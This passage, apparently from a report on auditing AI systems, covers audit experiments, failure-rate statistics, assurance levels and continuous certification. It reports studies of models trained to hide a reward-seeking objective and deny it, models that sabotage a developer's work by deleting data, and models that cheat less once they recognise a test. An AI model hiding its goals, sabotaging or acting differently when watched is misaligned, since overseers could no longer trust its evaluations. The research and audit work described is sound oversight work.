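The best-known experiment of this kind is reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, even when users would not want it. For instance, the model added chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong. They also trained it not to admit to this objective.

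Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they attacked the model with unusual prompts, searched its training data and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can interpret. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective. This fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but one team's failure is weak evidence, especially as the teams also differed in skill.

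Unlike human auditors, who can't repeat the game once they know the answer, AI agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that solved the game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, but when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Searching the training data and using tools to interpret activations were key to winning. These rates may overstate the agents' ability, since the researchers had used the same game while developing them.

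A larger experiment gave a less clear-cut result. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the hidden behaviour in each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

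| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose first words the auditor has written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work through inputs and outputs. White-box tools helped with some of the easier models, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made almost no difference with models that had learned their behaviour from examples. The agent sometimes ignored good evidence from a tool or failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

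Queries therefore did better here than Casper and colleagues' work suggests they would, but this only partly supports query-only audits. A customer typing into a chat window can't make a model write the user's side of the conversation, so even a "black-box" auditor needs more control than the public has. The agent also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might make better use of the white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't give the agent a tool for searching the training data, which had helped so much in the earlier game.

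Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the experiment shows little about false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) mixed three sabotaging models with two benign ones. The saboteurs had learned to damage Anthropic's internal work, for example by deleting data. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to review its reports. The auditor classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

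The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including written statements of their intention to sabotage, but lost it when summarising thousands of conversations. The human found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An auditor who receives only a developer's summary of its automated tests could miss the same sort of evidence. The test was easy, though, because the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did.

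### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose an auditor sends a model *n* requests and none of them produces a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, each request has a chance of 1 − *p* of going well, so the chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which that chance is just 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

The exact solution is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n* this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

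| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the formula to software that detects AI-written text. It calculates that 2,995 tests without a false alarm are enough to put the upper limit on the false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Drug-safety specialists use the same "rule of three" to estimate an upper limit for the risk of a side effect that nobody had during a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

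A bound of 1% means that if the true failure rate were 1% or more, the auditor would have had at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 tests. It does not mean that the rate is 1%, or that there is a 95% chance that it is lower, and the true rate could be zero. If one of the 300 tests had failed, the bound would have risen to about 1.6%.

Even a low upper bound on the failure rate allows many failures in a heavily used system. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. After 3,000 clean tests, a model could still fail a million times in a day of a billion requests. That may be tolerable if the failures are clumsy answers, but hardly if they are working recipes for a nerve agent.

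Jones and colleagues get more information from a small test by estimating how likely each query is to produce a failure, even if the model nearly always refuses it, rather than recording only whether it fails. The highest of these probabilities rises fairly regularly as the number of queries grows, so they could use 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. Of their forecasts for misuse, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true figure. An auditor could use such forecasts to decide what to test further, but a factor of ten is a wide margin of error for deciding whether a system passes. Most of these experiments also relied on the probabilities the model gave to particular words, which an auditor who can only send queries and read the replies may not see.

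With those probabilities, an auditor can also prove a minimum failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches the possible answers to a prompt for harmful ones and adds up their probabilities. The true chance of a harmful answer is at least that total. This could help an auditor whose client dismisses a harmful answer as a fluke, but it applies to only one prompt at a time.

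### When the bound fails

The 3/*n* rule depends on several assumptions, and an audit can break any of them:

- The tests must be independent. If an auditor writes 30 requests and rewords each one ten times, there are 300 tests on paper. If the model treats all ten versions alike, there are really only 30, and the bound is nearly 10%.
- The auditor must fix the number of tests beforehand and report all of them. If the true failure rate is 1%, a run of 300 tests has about a 5% chance of coming out clean. A company that commissions ten runs and publishes the best one has about a 40% chance of getting a clean result.
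- The grader must recognise every failure. If it misses half of them, a bound of 1% becomes 2%.
- The settings must match those that customers use. In one example from Nazeri and colleagues, a prompt produced no harmful answers at one setting for the randomness of the output and four at a higher one.
- The requests must resemble real use. A test in English says little about requests in Hindi, and attackers will try whatever the auditor left out.
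- The model must behave during the test as it does at other times.

Auditors can largely control how many tests they run and how well they grade them, but it is harder to make the tests resemble real use. Unrealistic tests can overstate or understate how often a model fails. Researchers often search for situations in which a model misbehaves, and the failure rates they find can be much higher than those in normal use. Anthropic advises caution about its own frequency estimates for this reason. A red team that makes a model misbehave in 20% of its conversations has shown that the problem exists, but not how often customers will encounter it.

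### Models that recognise a test

The weakest of these assumptions is now that a model behaves the same when tested as it does in use. In 2025 Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found low rates of deception, but could not rule out that this was partly because the model recognised the tests (Fortune, 2025).

A small experiment on a newer model suggests how large the effect can be. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time on a task that allowed cheating, but only 7% of the time when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. These numbers are tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison uses one artificial task. But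 if tests elsewhere understated failures by the same factor, a bound of 1% on the failure rate would really be about 5%.

Anthropic measures test awareness with tools that read the model's activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let that influence a choice, in 43% of its audit conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report the direction or size of the change in behaviour. Without that information, readers know that the test results are less reliable but can't correct for it.

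A single measure of test awareness may not be enough. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring it in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. For example, a model's activations may show signs that it recognises a test even though its behaviour doesn't change. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes that if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, auditors should state the conditions under which it behaved well rather than call it safe in general.

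Models also respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, published by the nonprofit lab Transluce in August 2026) used 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the US public. The researchers supplied each identity through Claude Code, a programming tool that normally shows the model the user's email address. They gave models the same tasks under every identity, with about 100 items for each.

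The tasks had nothing to do with the user. In one, Claude chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and then estimated how likely it was to act that way. In others, it estimated its chance of solving a hard problem, graded an answer, or responded to a request that might be harmful. Compared with the invented members of the public, well-known AI people had these effects on average:

- Claude's confidence that it would act as it had chosen fell by 1.4 percentage points.
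- Its estimated chance of solving a hard problem fell by 1.5 points.
- Its grades fell by 0.11 points out of 10.
- It wrote out its reasoning before answering the question about its confidence 4 percentage points more often.

These shifts are small, but they were much larger for some individuals. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5 points and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests with suspicion. For the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points. Outright refusals changed little on average. The researchers found no sign that anyone at the companies had intended these effects.

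They then compared Askell's identity with ordinary ones on 24 models from six families. Twenty-two reported lower confidence when the user was identified as Askell, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Reading the models' written reasoning is becoming a poor way to detect the effect. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in its reasoning 30% of the time, but the latest Claude and GPT models did so less than 3% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, mentioning it 63% of the time.

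The study probably overstates how often identity matters, because Zhong and colleagues ran a pilot and dropped tasks on which identity made no difference, including one with fairly objective answers. They also mostly measured models' self-reports rather than dangerous behaviour. Even so, an auditor who logs in with an auditing firm's email address, or tests a model on an obviously invented company, may see different behaviour from what customers will see. Auditors could check for this with little extra effort by running the same tests under several realistic identities and comparing the results.

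Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, went further, telling Krywko that auditors can't rely on test environments alone. He said they need to sample the model "when it doesn't think that you're looking", by reading a random selection of real conversations. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its study, was not convinced, because this approach "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

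Both are right about different uses of an audit. A random sample of real conversations resembles real use and gives the model no special cues that it is being tested, so the 3/*n* bound fits it much better. But the sample can only include what people have already done with the model, and it will seldom include anything rare. If one conversation in 100,000 involves a serious attempt to build a weapon, an auditor who reads 3,000 will probably see none. Deliberate tests can cover that case before an attacker tries it. Many ad-hoc audits also take place before launch, when there are no customer conversations to read.

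Auditors can also make tests more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor the instructions, tools and program code from real deployments. The average score on their measure of how well test conversations pass for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated did not change significantly. The models may not have been adjusting their behaviour in the less realistic tests, or the more realistic ones may still have been too easy to recognise. An outside auditor would need the developer to provide such materials.

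### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers combine access, time and trust. At each higher level, the auditor relies less on unverified claims from the company.

AAL-1, limited assurance, takes a few weeks to a few months and focuses on one system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its reasoning and switch off its filters. For most other matters, the auditor relies on written statements from the company and a few interviews. This is enough to find obvious gaps in the safeguards and dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could easily miss abilities that take more skill to bring out, or fail to notice that the company does not follow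 its own documents. Brundage and colleagues considered this level feasible in January 2026, and some evaluators had already reached it. They admit that some other professions would not call it an audit.

AAL-2, moderate assurance, takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor has grey-box access to the main systems, reads samples of the training and testing logs, and interviews staff in several departments. The auditor also repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. This can be enough to catch carelessness and selective reporting of results. The auditor could conclude that they had reproduced the company's tests and that the company had followed its release procedure, but they still have to assume that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. In January 2026 the paper predicted that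 this level would become feasible by the middle of the year if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets and auditors standardised their methods.

Real audits may not fit neatly into one level. Larkfield's auditor had only six weeks, which suggests AAL-1, but checked test logs and version numbers, as in AAL-2.

AAL-3, high assurance, would be a commitment of several years. The auditor could inspect any model, process or decision, and would monitor the company continuously. Records of computing use would help the auditor rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. An audit at this level would expose most concealment, as long as the monitoring worked and at least one of the auditors was honest and competent. The paper described this level as very difficult but possibly feasible by early 2027 if large investments began soon.

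AAL-4, very high assurance, resembles the verification of arms-control treaties. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, check the hardware for tampering and rely on records that the company could not secretly alter. The conclusion should hold even if the company were determined to cheat, so rival governments might use such audits to check an agreement on AI. It would still depend on nobody having found an unknown way to evade the checks or break the cryptography. Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-4 was not yet feasible and gave late 2027 as a possible date, again depending on investment. They guess that either of the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year.

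Brundage and colleagues want all frontier AI to meet at least AAL-1, and the leading companies to move up to AAL-2 soon. The levels mainly measure protection against mistakes and deception by the company. They don't directly measure how rare a failure the tests could detect, or whether the model recognised the tests. If an AAL-1 auditor and an AAL-2 auditor each ran 300 tests without a failure, they would have the same 1% upper bound on the failure rate, although the AAL-2 auditor could better check the assumptions behind it.

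AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to stay for years, so an ad-hoc audit can reach AAL-2 at most. Its conclusion always depends partly on the assumption that the company did not try to deceive the auditor.

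## One-off audits compared with continuous certification

Even if Larkfield had hidden nothing from its auditor, the report would describe the company only as of 10 June. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Continuous certification is meant to solve this problem, but it misses things a one-off audit can find.

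### How an audit goes out of date

An audit can go out of date in at least five ways, even if the auditor made no mistakes:

- The model changes. The X-ray vendor retrains its model and ships version 4.3. The new version may catch more pneumonias in older patients or fewer, so the 86% that the auditor measured no longer describes it.
- The prompt changes. Many products built on language models have standing instructions that users never see. If a hospital adds "keep answers short" to its chatbot's instructions, the chatbot may stop advising people with chest pain to call an ambulance.
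- The tools change. An AI agent that could only draft emails gets permission to send them, so nobody has a chance to correct its mistakes first.
- The use changes. The hospital starts using the X-ray model on children. The software is the same, but the auditor tested it only on adults.
- The standard changes. Its drafters raise the minimum from 90% to 95%, and the model's 94% for patients under 65 becomes a failure.

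The vendor may not even know about a change, for instance if its product relies on another company's model and that company updates it.

Suppose a system changes materially every six weeks. A yearly audit examines one of the eight or nine versions that customers use that year, so its findings on behaviour describe the live version for about 6 of 52 weeks, or 12% of the time. Even this is optimistic, because if the auditor needs six weeks, as Larkfield's did, the company may have replaced the version by the time the auditor signs the report.

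Findings about an organisation usually stay true for longer than findings about a model. If the auditor found that a named officer approves every launch, a new version of the model does not make that false. A certificate for a company's management system can last for years partly because it establishes little about any particular model. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, describes the same trade-off in cybersecurity, where a more detailed certification may be valid for a shorter time.

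### How long a breach goes unseen

Suppose a developer's filter that blocks requests for help with weapons fails on a random day and stays off until somebody checks it. If the checks are evenly spaced and always catch the fault, the failure goes unnoticed for an average of half the interval between checks.

| Time between checks | Average time unseen |
|---|---|
| One year | 6 months |
| Three months | 6.5 weeks |
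| One week | 3.5 days |
| One day | 12 hours |

Real checks miss things. If each check has an independent chance *q* of catching the fault, and the checks are a time *T* apart, the average becomes

*T* × (1/*q* − 1/2)

If each check has a probability *q* of finding a fault, the first check comes half an interval after the fault appears, on average, and finding it takes another 1/*q* − 1 intervals. A yearly audit that always finds the fault therefore finds it after six months on average. Quarterly checks that each have a 40% chance of finding it also average six months, while those with a 10% chance average more than two years. More frequent checks find faults sooner only if they are reasonably thorough.

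The formula overstates the benefit of repeating automated checks because it assumes they are independent, and they seldom are. If a scan can't recognise a certain type of failure today, it will probably miss it tomorrow too, so running it every hour won't help.

A yearly test of a live system can miss a short breach. If a filter was off for two weeks and somebody then repaired it, the test has only about a 4% chance of falling within those two weeks. An auditor who reads a full year of logs could still find the breach.

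### Three-year certificates with yearly visits

Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, follow a three-year cycle. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS* (2026), which an Indian accreditation body uses to assess certifiers, reproduces the rules:

1. In the first stage of the initial audit, the auditors study the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for the second.
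2. In the second stage, they check whether the company follows its own policies and procedures. People who did not take part in the audit then decide whether to issue the certificate.
3. The certifier carries out surveillance audits in the first and second years, starting no more than 12 months after the decision.
4. In the third year, before the certificate expires, a recertification audit covers all the requirements again.

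The surveillance audits take about a third as long as the initial one, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Schellman, the assessment firm that Desai runs, calls them "abbreviated reviews" that cover only a sample of the standard's controls. Each one must cover certain subjects, such as complaints, changes and the company's response to earlier failings. The certifier agrees the dates with the company in advance.

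Between visits, the certifier depends largely on the company to report anything that may affect its management system. The examples in the rules include a new owner, new key managers and major changes to processes, but not a new version of a model, and a company may well decide it doesn't have to report one.

The certifier must suspend the certificate if the company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or if it refuses the scheduled audits. A suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the company has not solved the problem by the certifier's deadline, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

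An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate counts as continuous certification in the sense used here because the certification body can suspend it, but most of the evidence still comes from point-in-time audits. A system that changes every six weeks goes through 26 versions in three years.

Product certificates can last just as long. Those issued by UL Solutions, a US testing and certification company, expire automatically after three years, according to its *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026). The EU's AI Act lets outside bodies issue certificates lasting up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four years for other high-risk uses, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44*. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, so the main danger is a series of smaller changes that nobody considers substantial.

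### Retesting every three months

AIUC-1, the private standard for AI agents, has a shorter cycle. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which sells customer-service agents, a certificate lasts 12 months but stays valid only if the company has the agent tested at least every three months. Getting the certificate takes roughly four to ten weeks.

Outside testers have to do much of the quarterly work. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists tests for harmful outputs (including angry responses, high-risk advice, bias and deception) and for answers outside the agent's intended subject. Matters that change more slowly are checked less often. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), an entry for a certified sales-coaching product, describes quarterly red-teaming and annual reviews of operational, legal and technical controls.

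If the agent changes every six weeks, quarterly tests cover four of its eight or nine versions in a year. Customers then use a tested version for about 24 of 52 weeks, compared with 6 under a yearly audit. For the rest of the year, they use an untested version with a valid certificate. Quarterly testing is still a large improvement, and probably about as much as people can do by hand at a reasonable price.

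### Turning requirements into metrics

ETSI, one of the EU's three official standards bodies, went further in January 2026 when it published *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008), which specifies how software can do most of the checking. The AI Act does not require companies to use this method, but according to the specification, future harmonised standards will probably require some form of continuous assessment.

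The method has five main steps:

1. The company collects the requirements that apply to its system from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies.
2. It translates them into metrics. Each requirement gets a measurement method, a frequency and, usually, a threshold for passing.
3. The people who will rely on the results review and approve this plan. They do so again only if the system, its data or the requirements change significantly.
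4. Software collects evidence, such as logs and test results, and compares the measurements with the thresholds. It does this on a schedule, whenever the company deploys a new model, and after warning signs such as a drop in performance.
5. The results determine the system's conformity status. If a measurement misses its threshold, the status changes or the system loses it.

In the first of ETSI's two fictional examples, an AI assistant summarises customers' support tickets and must not reveal personal data. Software scans the assistant's outputs and logs every week, and again whenever the company deploys a new version. Personal data may appear in at most 0.5% of outputs and log entries. The scan finds it in 0.3%, so the assistant passes.

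The second example is a model that forecasts demand for an online retailer. Its forecasts will get worse if customers' behaviour drifts away from the data used in training. The company measures this every day with the population stability index, which compares the share of the data in each category then and now:

index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose half of the orders in the training data came from returning customers, and three-quarters do now. The other orders have then fallen from half to a quarter:

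- returning customers: (0.75 − 0.50) × ln(0.75 / 0.50) = 0.10
- other customers: (0.25 − 0.50) × ln(0.25 / 0.50) = 0.17
- index: 0.10 + 0.17 = 0.27

In ETSI's example, the index is 0.27, where zero would mean no change, and it has been above the limit of 0.20 for three days in a row. The model's status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the company has eight days to retrain it on recent data. A yearly audit could easily have taken place months after the forecasts went wrong.

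A company can use the method to assess itself, or give the evidence to an outside auditor or certifier. In the most automated version, which ETSI calls a "living certificate", the certifier's software reads the evidence through a secure connection and can trigger a renewal or revocation. The company is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certifier for judging it impartially.

The company being audited has a lot of influence over the result. It defines the scope, chooses the metrics and sets the thresholds, although any outside auditor must verify or formally accept the plan. The assessment excludes any risk the company decides to accept.

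In the support-ticket example, the company's engineers decided that 0.5% was acceptable, partly because scanners raise false alarms. But scanners also miss leaks. If this one detects only half of them and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 0.6% and the assistant should have failed. The specification requires companies to identify such sources of uncertainty, which gives an auditor a starting point.

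### What automated checks miss

Support for continuous checks is growing. In an April 2026 letter to the industry about its use of AI, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, criticised companies for relying on point-in-time and sample-based methods. It called these methods "ill suited to probabilistic models that learn, adapt and degrade over time".

Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, agrees with the regulator but objects to the conclusion that monitoring can replace audits. A monitoring system is itself software, and somebody has to establish that its metrics measure what the requirements are about, that its thresholds are sensible, and, if an AI model grades the answers, how often that model is wrong. Checking it with another unverified system raises the same questions about the second system, so at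 some point an independent person has to examine the monitoring on a particular day.

Shea Brown runs BABL AI, which sells this kind of audit, but the ETSI specification supports his position because it requires people to approve the plan before the automatic checks begin. When ETSI (2026) announced the specification, it called point-in-time audits "no longer sufficient", which is a weaker claim than calling them unnecessary. Brown expects audits of the monitoring to take weeks and to happen less often than audits of the AI system would, because the monitoring changes more slowly. He adds that a company without the skills to evaluate an AI system once probably lacks the skills to build a reliable monitor for it.

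Even good monitoring covers only what somebody has turned into a metric. Larkfield refused to let its auditor examine the unfiltered version, so it would have been unlikely to build a dashboard for it. Human auditors can follow up an engineer's chance remark, ask why minutes are missing, or notice that nobody in a meeting wants to answer a question.

Companies can also game metrics. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit warns that measurements can create perverse incentives. Suppose the team behind the support-ticket assistant has to stay under the 0.5% limit, and the scanner finds phone numbers by looking for strings of digits. The team could lower the measured rate by having the assistant write the numbers out in words, but the assistant would reveal just as much. Companies can prepare for a one-off audit too, but an auditor can ask different questions each time, while the engineers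 see the automated test every week.

### Unannounced and event-triggered audits

A company that knows the date of its yearly audit can turn a costly safeguard off for 50 weeks and turn it back on for the two weeks around the visit. If the auditor looks only at the current state of the system, the company passes. An unannounced visit on a random day would have a 96% chance of finding the safeguard off. If the company turned it off for only half the year, one random visit would have a 50% chance of finding it off, and two would have a 75% chance of finding it off at least once.

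Few ad-hoc audits are unannounced, because the auditee usually commissions them and agrees the dates. The exceptions depend on someone else having the right to audit without notice, which a buyer could write into a contract, for example. According to NABCB's checklist, ISO certifiers may audit a client at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint, respond to a change or follow up a suspension. They must explain the conditions for such audits beforehand, but not the dates. An auditor can also test the public version of a model on any day without telling the developer, so unannounced audits mostly require permission when the evidence is inside the company.

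An audit can instead follow an event, such as a new release or a serious incident. Auditors then spend their time on systems whose risk has just changed, but somebody has to decide which events are important enough to require an audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new review, whereas financial auditors have established thresholds for what is material.

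Setting the threshold too low is expensive. If Larkfield ordered a $300,000 to $600,000 light audit for each of its six-weekly updates, it would spend about $2.6 million to $5.2 million a year. If the threshold is too high, a company can make a series of small changes without triggering a review. Suppose a review is due when a score on a dangerous-capability test rises by five points, and each update adds two. No single update triggers a review, but after five updates the score is ten points higher. Comparing each version with the last audited version, instead of the previous one, would close this loophole.

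The company is usually the first to know about a change or an incident, so event-triggered audits also depend on its willingness to report them. Automated monitoring can help by alerting the auditor to sudden changes in the system's behaviour, even if the company does not report them.

### When the threat of an audit deters

Audits can also prevent breaches, if companies expect auditors to find them. A company that weighs only the fine will comply if

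chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

Illinois can fine a company at most $1 million for a first violation of its AI safety law. If a violation has a 50% chance of being detected and fined in full, the expected fine is $500,000, which would deter only violations that gain the company less than that. If auditors detect half of all violations, and half of those lead to the full fine, the expected fine falls to $250,000.

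Better auditing can raise the expected fine to at most $1 million, which is what a developer would pay if it were certain to be caught. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $27 million a day, so skipping a safety test to launch a few days earlier could be worth far more than the fine.

More frequent checks also reduce what a company can gain from a breach. Suppose a company saves $300,000 a month by leaving out a safeguard, and every check is certain to detect this and result in a $1 million fine. If the company starts the day after a yearly audit, it saves $3.6 million before the next one and is still $2.6 million ahead after the fine. With quarterly checks, it would save only $900,000 and lose $100,000 overall, so the same fine would deter the breach.

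Lost business can matter more than the fine. If discovery would also cost the company $20 million in contracts, a 50% chance of detection makes the expected loss $10.5 million. However, customers can react only if they hear about the breach. If a detected breach has a one-in-four chance of becoming public, the expected loss is

0.5 × ($1 million + 0.25 × $20 million) = $3 million

Redacted or confidential reports weaken deterrence even when the auditor does excellent work. The threat of reputational damage also deters less if customers have no alternative. The threat of a suspended certificate may be stronger, at least if buyers require a valid one and check its status.

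The calculation assumes that a company breaks rules whenever doing so is profitable. Many managers would not, and many breaches are mistakes. Larkfield may have skipped its toxin test out of carelessness, without weighing the gain against a fine. The prospect of an audit might have made staff more careful with their records, but for honest mistakes, how soon somebody notices usually matters more.

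### Combining the approaches

Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as governance, security and safety culture, in depth once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would trigger separate reviews. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, such as the model's behaviour and settings. A lead auditor would combine the evidence.

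Each conclusion would also state the conditions on which it depends, including the version of the model, its safety settings and the way in which customers reach it. If one of these changes materially, the conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower status until somebody reviews it. Applied to Larkfield, the scheme might look like this:

| Conclusion | How to keep it current | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|
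| The company follows its launch procedure | An in-depth review every year | The company changes the procedure |
| The model scored 44% on the toxin test, below the limit of 50% | A review after each major training run or release | The company trains the model further |
| The filter is running on every public version | Automated checks every hour | Somebody changes the filter or turns it off |

Aviation already works somewhat like this. An organisation that changes so much it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval. But AI systems change far more often, and their behaviour can shift gradually without anyone deciding to change it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to warn auditors of upcoming changes, but also caution auditors against overreacting to them. Customers would soon stop reading the notices if audit conclusions lapsed after every trivial update.

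The full scheme requires an auditor who keeps working with the company, so an ad-hoc audit can provide only part of it. But any auditor can put an expiry condition in a report with almost no extra work. Larkfield's auditor could have written that the conclusion on testing lapses when the company next trains the model, and on 31 December at the latest. The contract could also have required Larkfield to post a notice next to the report when the conclusion lapses, since customers have no other easy way to find out.

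## Who carries out audits and whether they are competent

Larkfield's auditor had to check a signed approval, judge whether extra training could have raised a toxin score by three points, and get staff to talk freely enough for an engineer to mention the unfiltered model. Few people can do all three. The organisations that offer to examine AI systems come from different professions, and most are good at some of this work but inexperienced in the rest.

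### Accountants, certifiers and algorithm auditors

Accounting firms and certification bodies have carried out audits outside AI for decades, and they know how to sample records, trace a claim back to a document and have a colleague review the conclusion before anyone signs it. BSI, a certification body, has certified KPMG Australia against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. BSI (2025) reported that the Big Four accounting firms were thought to be launching their own AI audit programmes.

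Desai, whose firm Schellman belongs to this group, says assurance professionals have experience with governance, internal controls and evidence, while technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them. She thinks both are necessary and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. An accountant could check whether Larkfield had run all 12 of its biological-weapons tests on the right version, but might not realise that the tests were too easy.

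Smaller firms such as ORCAA, BABL AI and Eticas specialise in auditing algorithms, often those in hiring software. Their skills in statistics and audit procedure would suit the hospital's X-ray model fairly well. A frontier model is harder for them to audit because they may also need specialists in biology and cyberattacks.

### Evaluators of frontier models

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are the best-known outside organisations that test frontier models. They can design new tests, bring out abilities that a model doesn't show in ordinary use, and recognise when a low score only means that the tester did not try hard enough.

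METR avoids calling itself an auditor. Its post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything" and describes its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements. METR said its priority was the science of evaluation, which others could then use in audits. Apollo Research uses the term "audit" more broadly. Its *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* describes five categories of audit, one of which, testing a system's capabilities and alignment, is an evaluation under the definitions used here.

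These labels don't reliably describe the work. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports judged the company's claims against internal documents and interviews, so they have more elements of an audit than some work called an audit. Transluce's study of how models respond to different users had no auditee and no standard to pass, so it was research rather than an audit, though auditors can use it. AVERI, the institute that Brundage founded, did not carry out audits itself when it launched, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*.

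Evaluators often lack audit practice. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that AI safety researchers may have no formal audit experience or may not be independent enough for Illinois's law, while financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety. A researcher who finds a surprising new behaviour may well want to pursue it, but in an audit with two weeks left, they have to finish checking the other commitments first. They also have to keep records good enough for someone else to repeat the work.

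### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test advanced models. Government testers don't depend on fees from developers, and they can use classified weapons knowledge that private firms seldom have.

These government bodies have a narrow remit. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes the Institute's work as research, evaluations and safeguard testing, focused on security risks from advanced AI. The roadmap distinguishes this work from assurance for AI in general, so the hospital could not expect the Institute to check its X-ray model. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 created a government review of new frontier models, but developers take part voluntarily, according to Latham & Watkins.

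Most people working on independent verification in the United States expect private bodies to do the auditing. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that they think government is too slow for a fast-moving technology and that politics would interfere with staffing and funding. States have even smaller budgets. But Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that a bill she was working on would have the government do some of the auditing while private capacity grows. This seems sensible for the first few years, as long as the government can hire the people it needs before private firms do.

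### Academics and journalists

Researchers and reporters can examine a system without asking the company. *Gender Shades* is the classic academic example. In journalism, The Markup's Citizen Browser Project collected what a panel of recruited users saw on Facebook. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) lists the project in its bibliography with the subtitle "Auditing the Algorithms of Disinformation". People who do this work readily call it auditing, even when they have no published standard.

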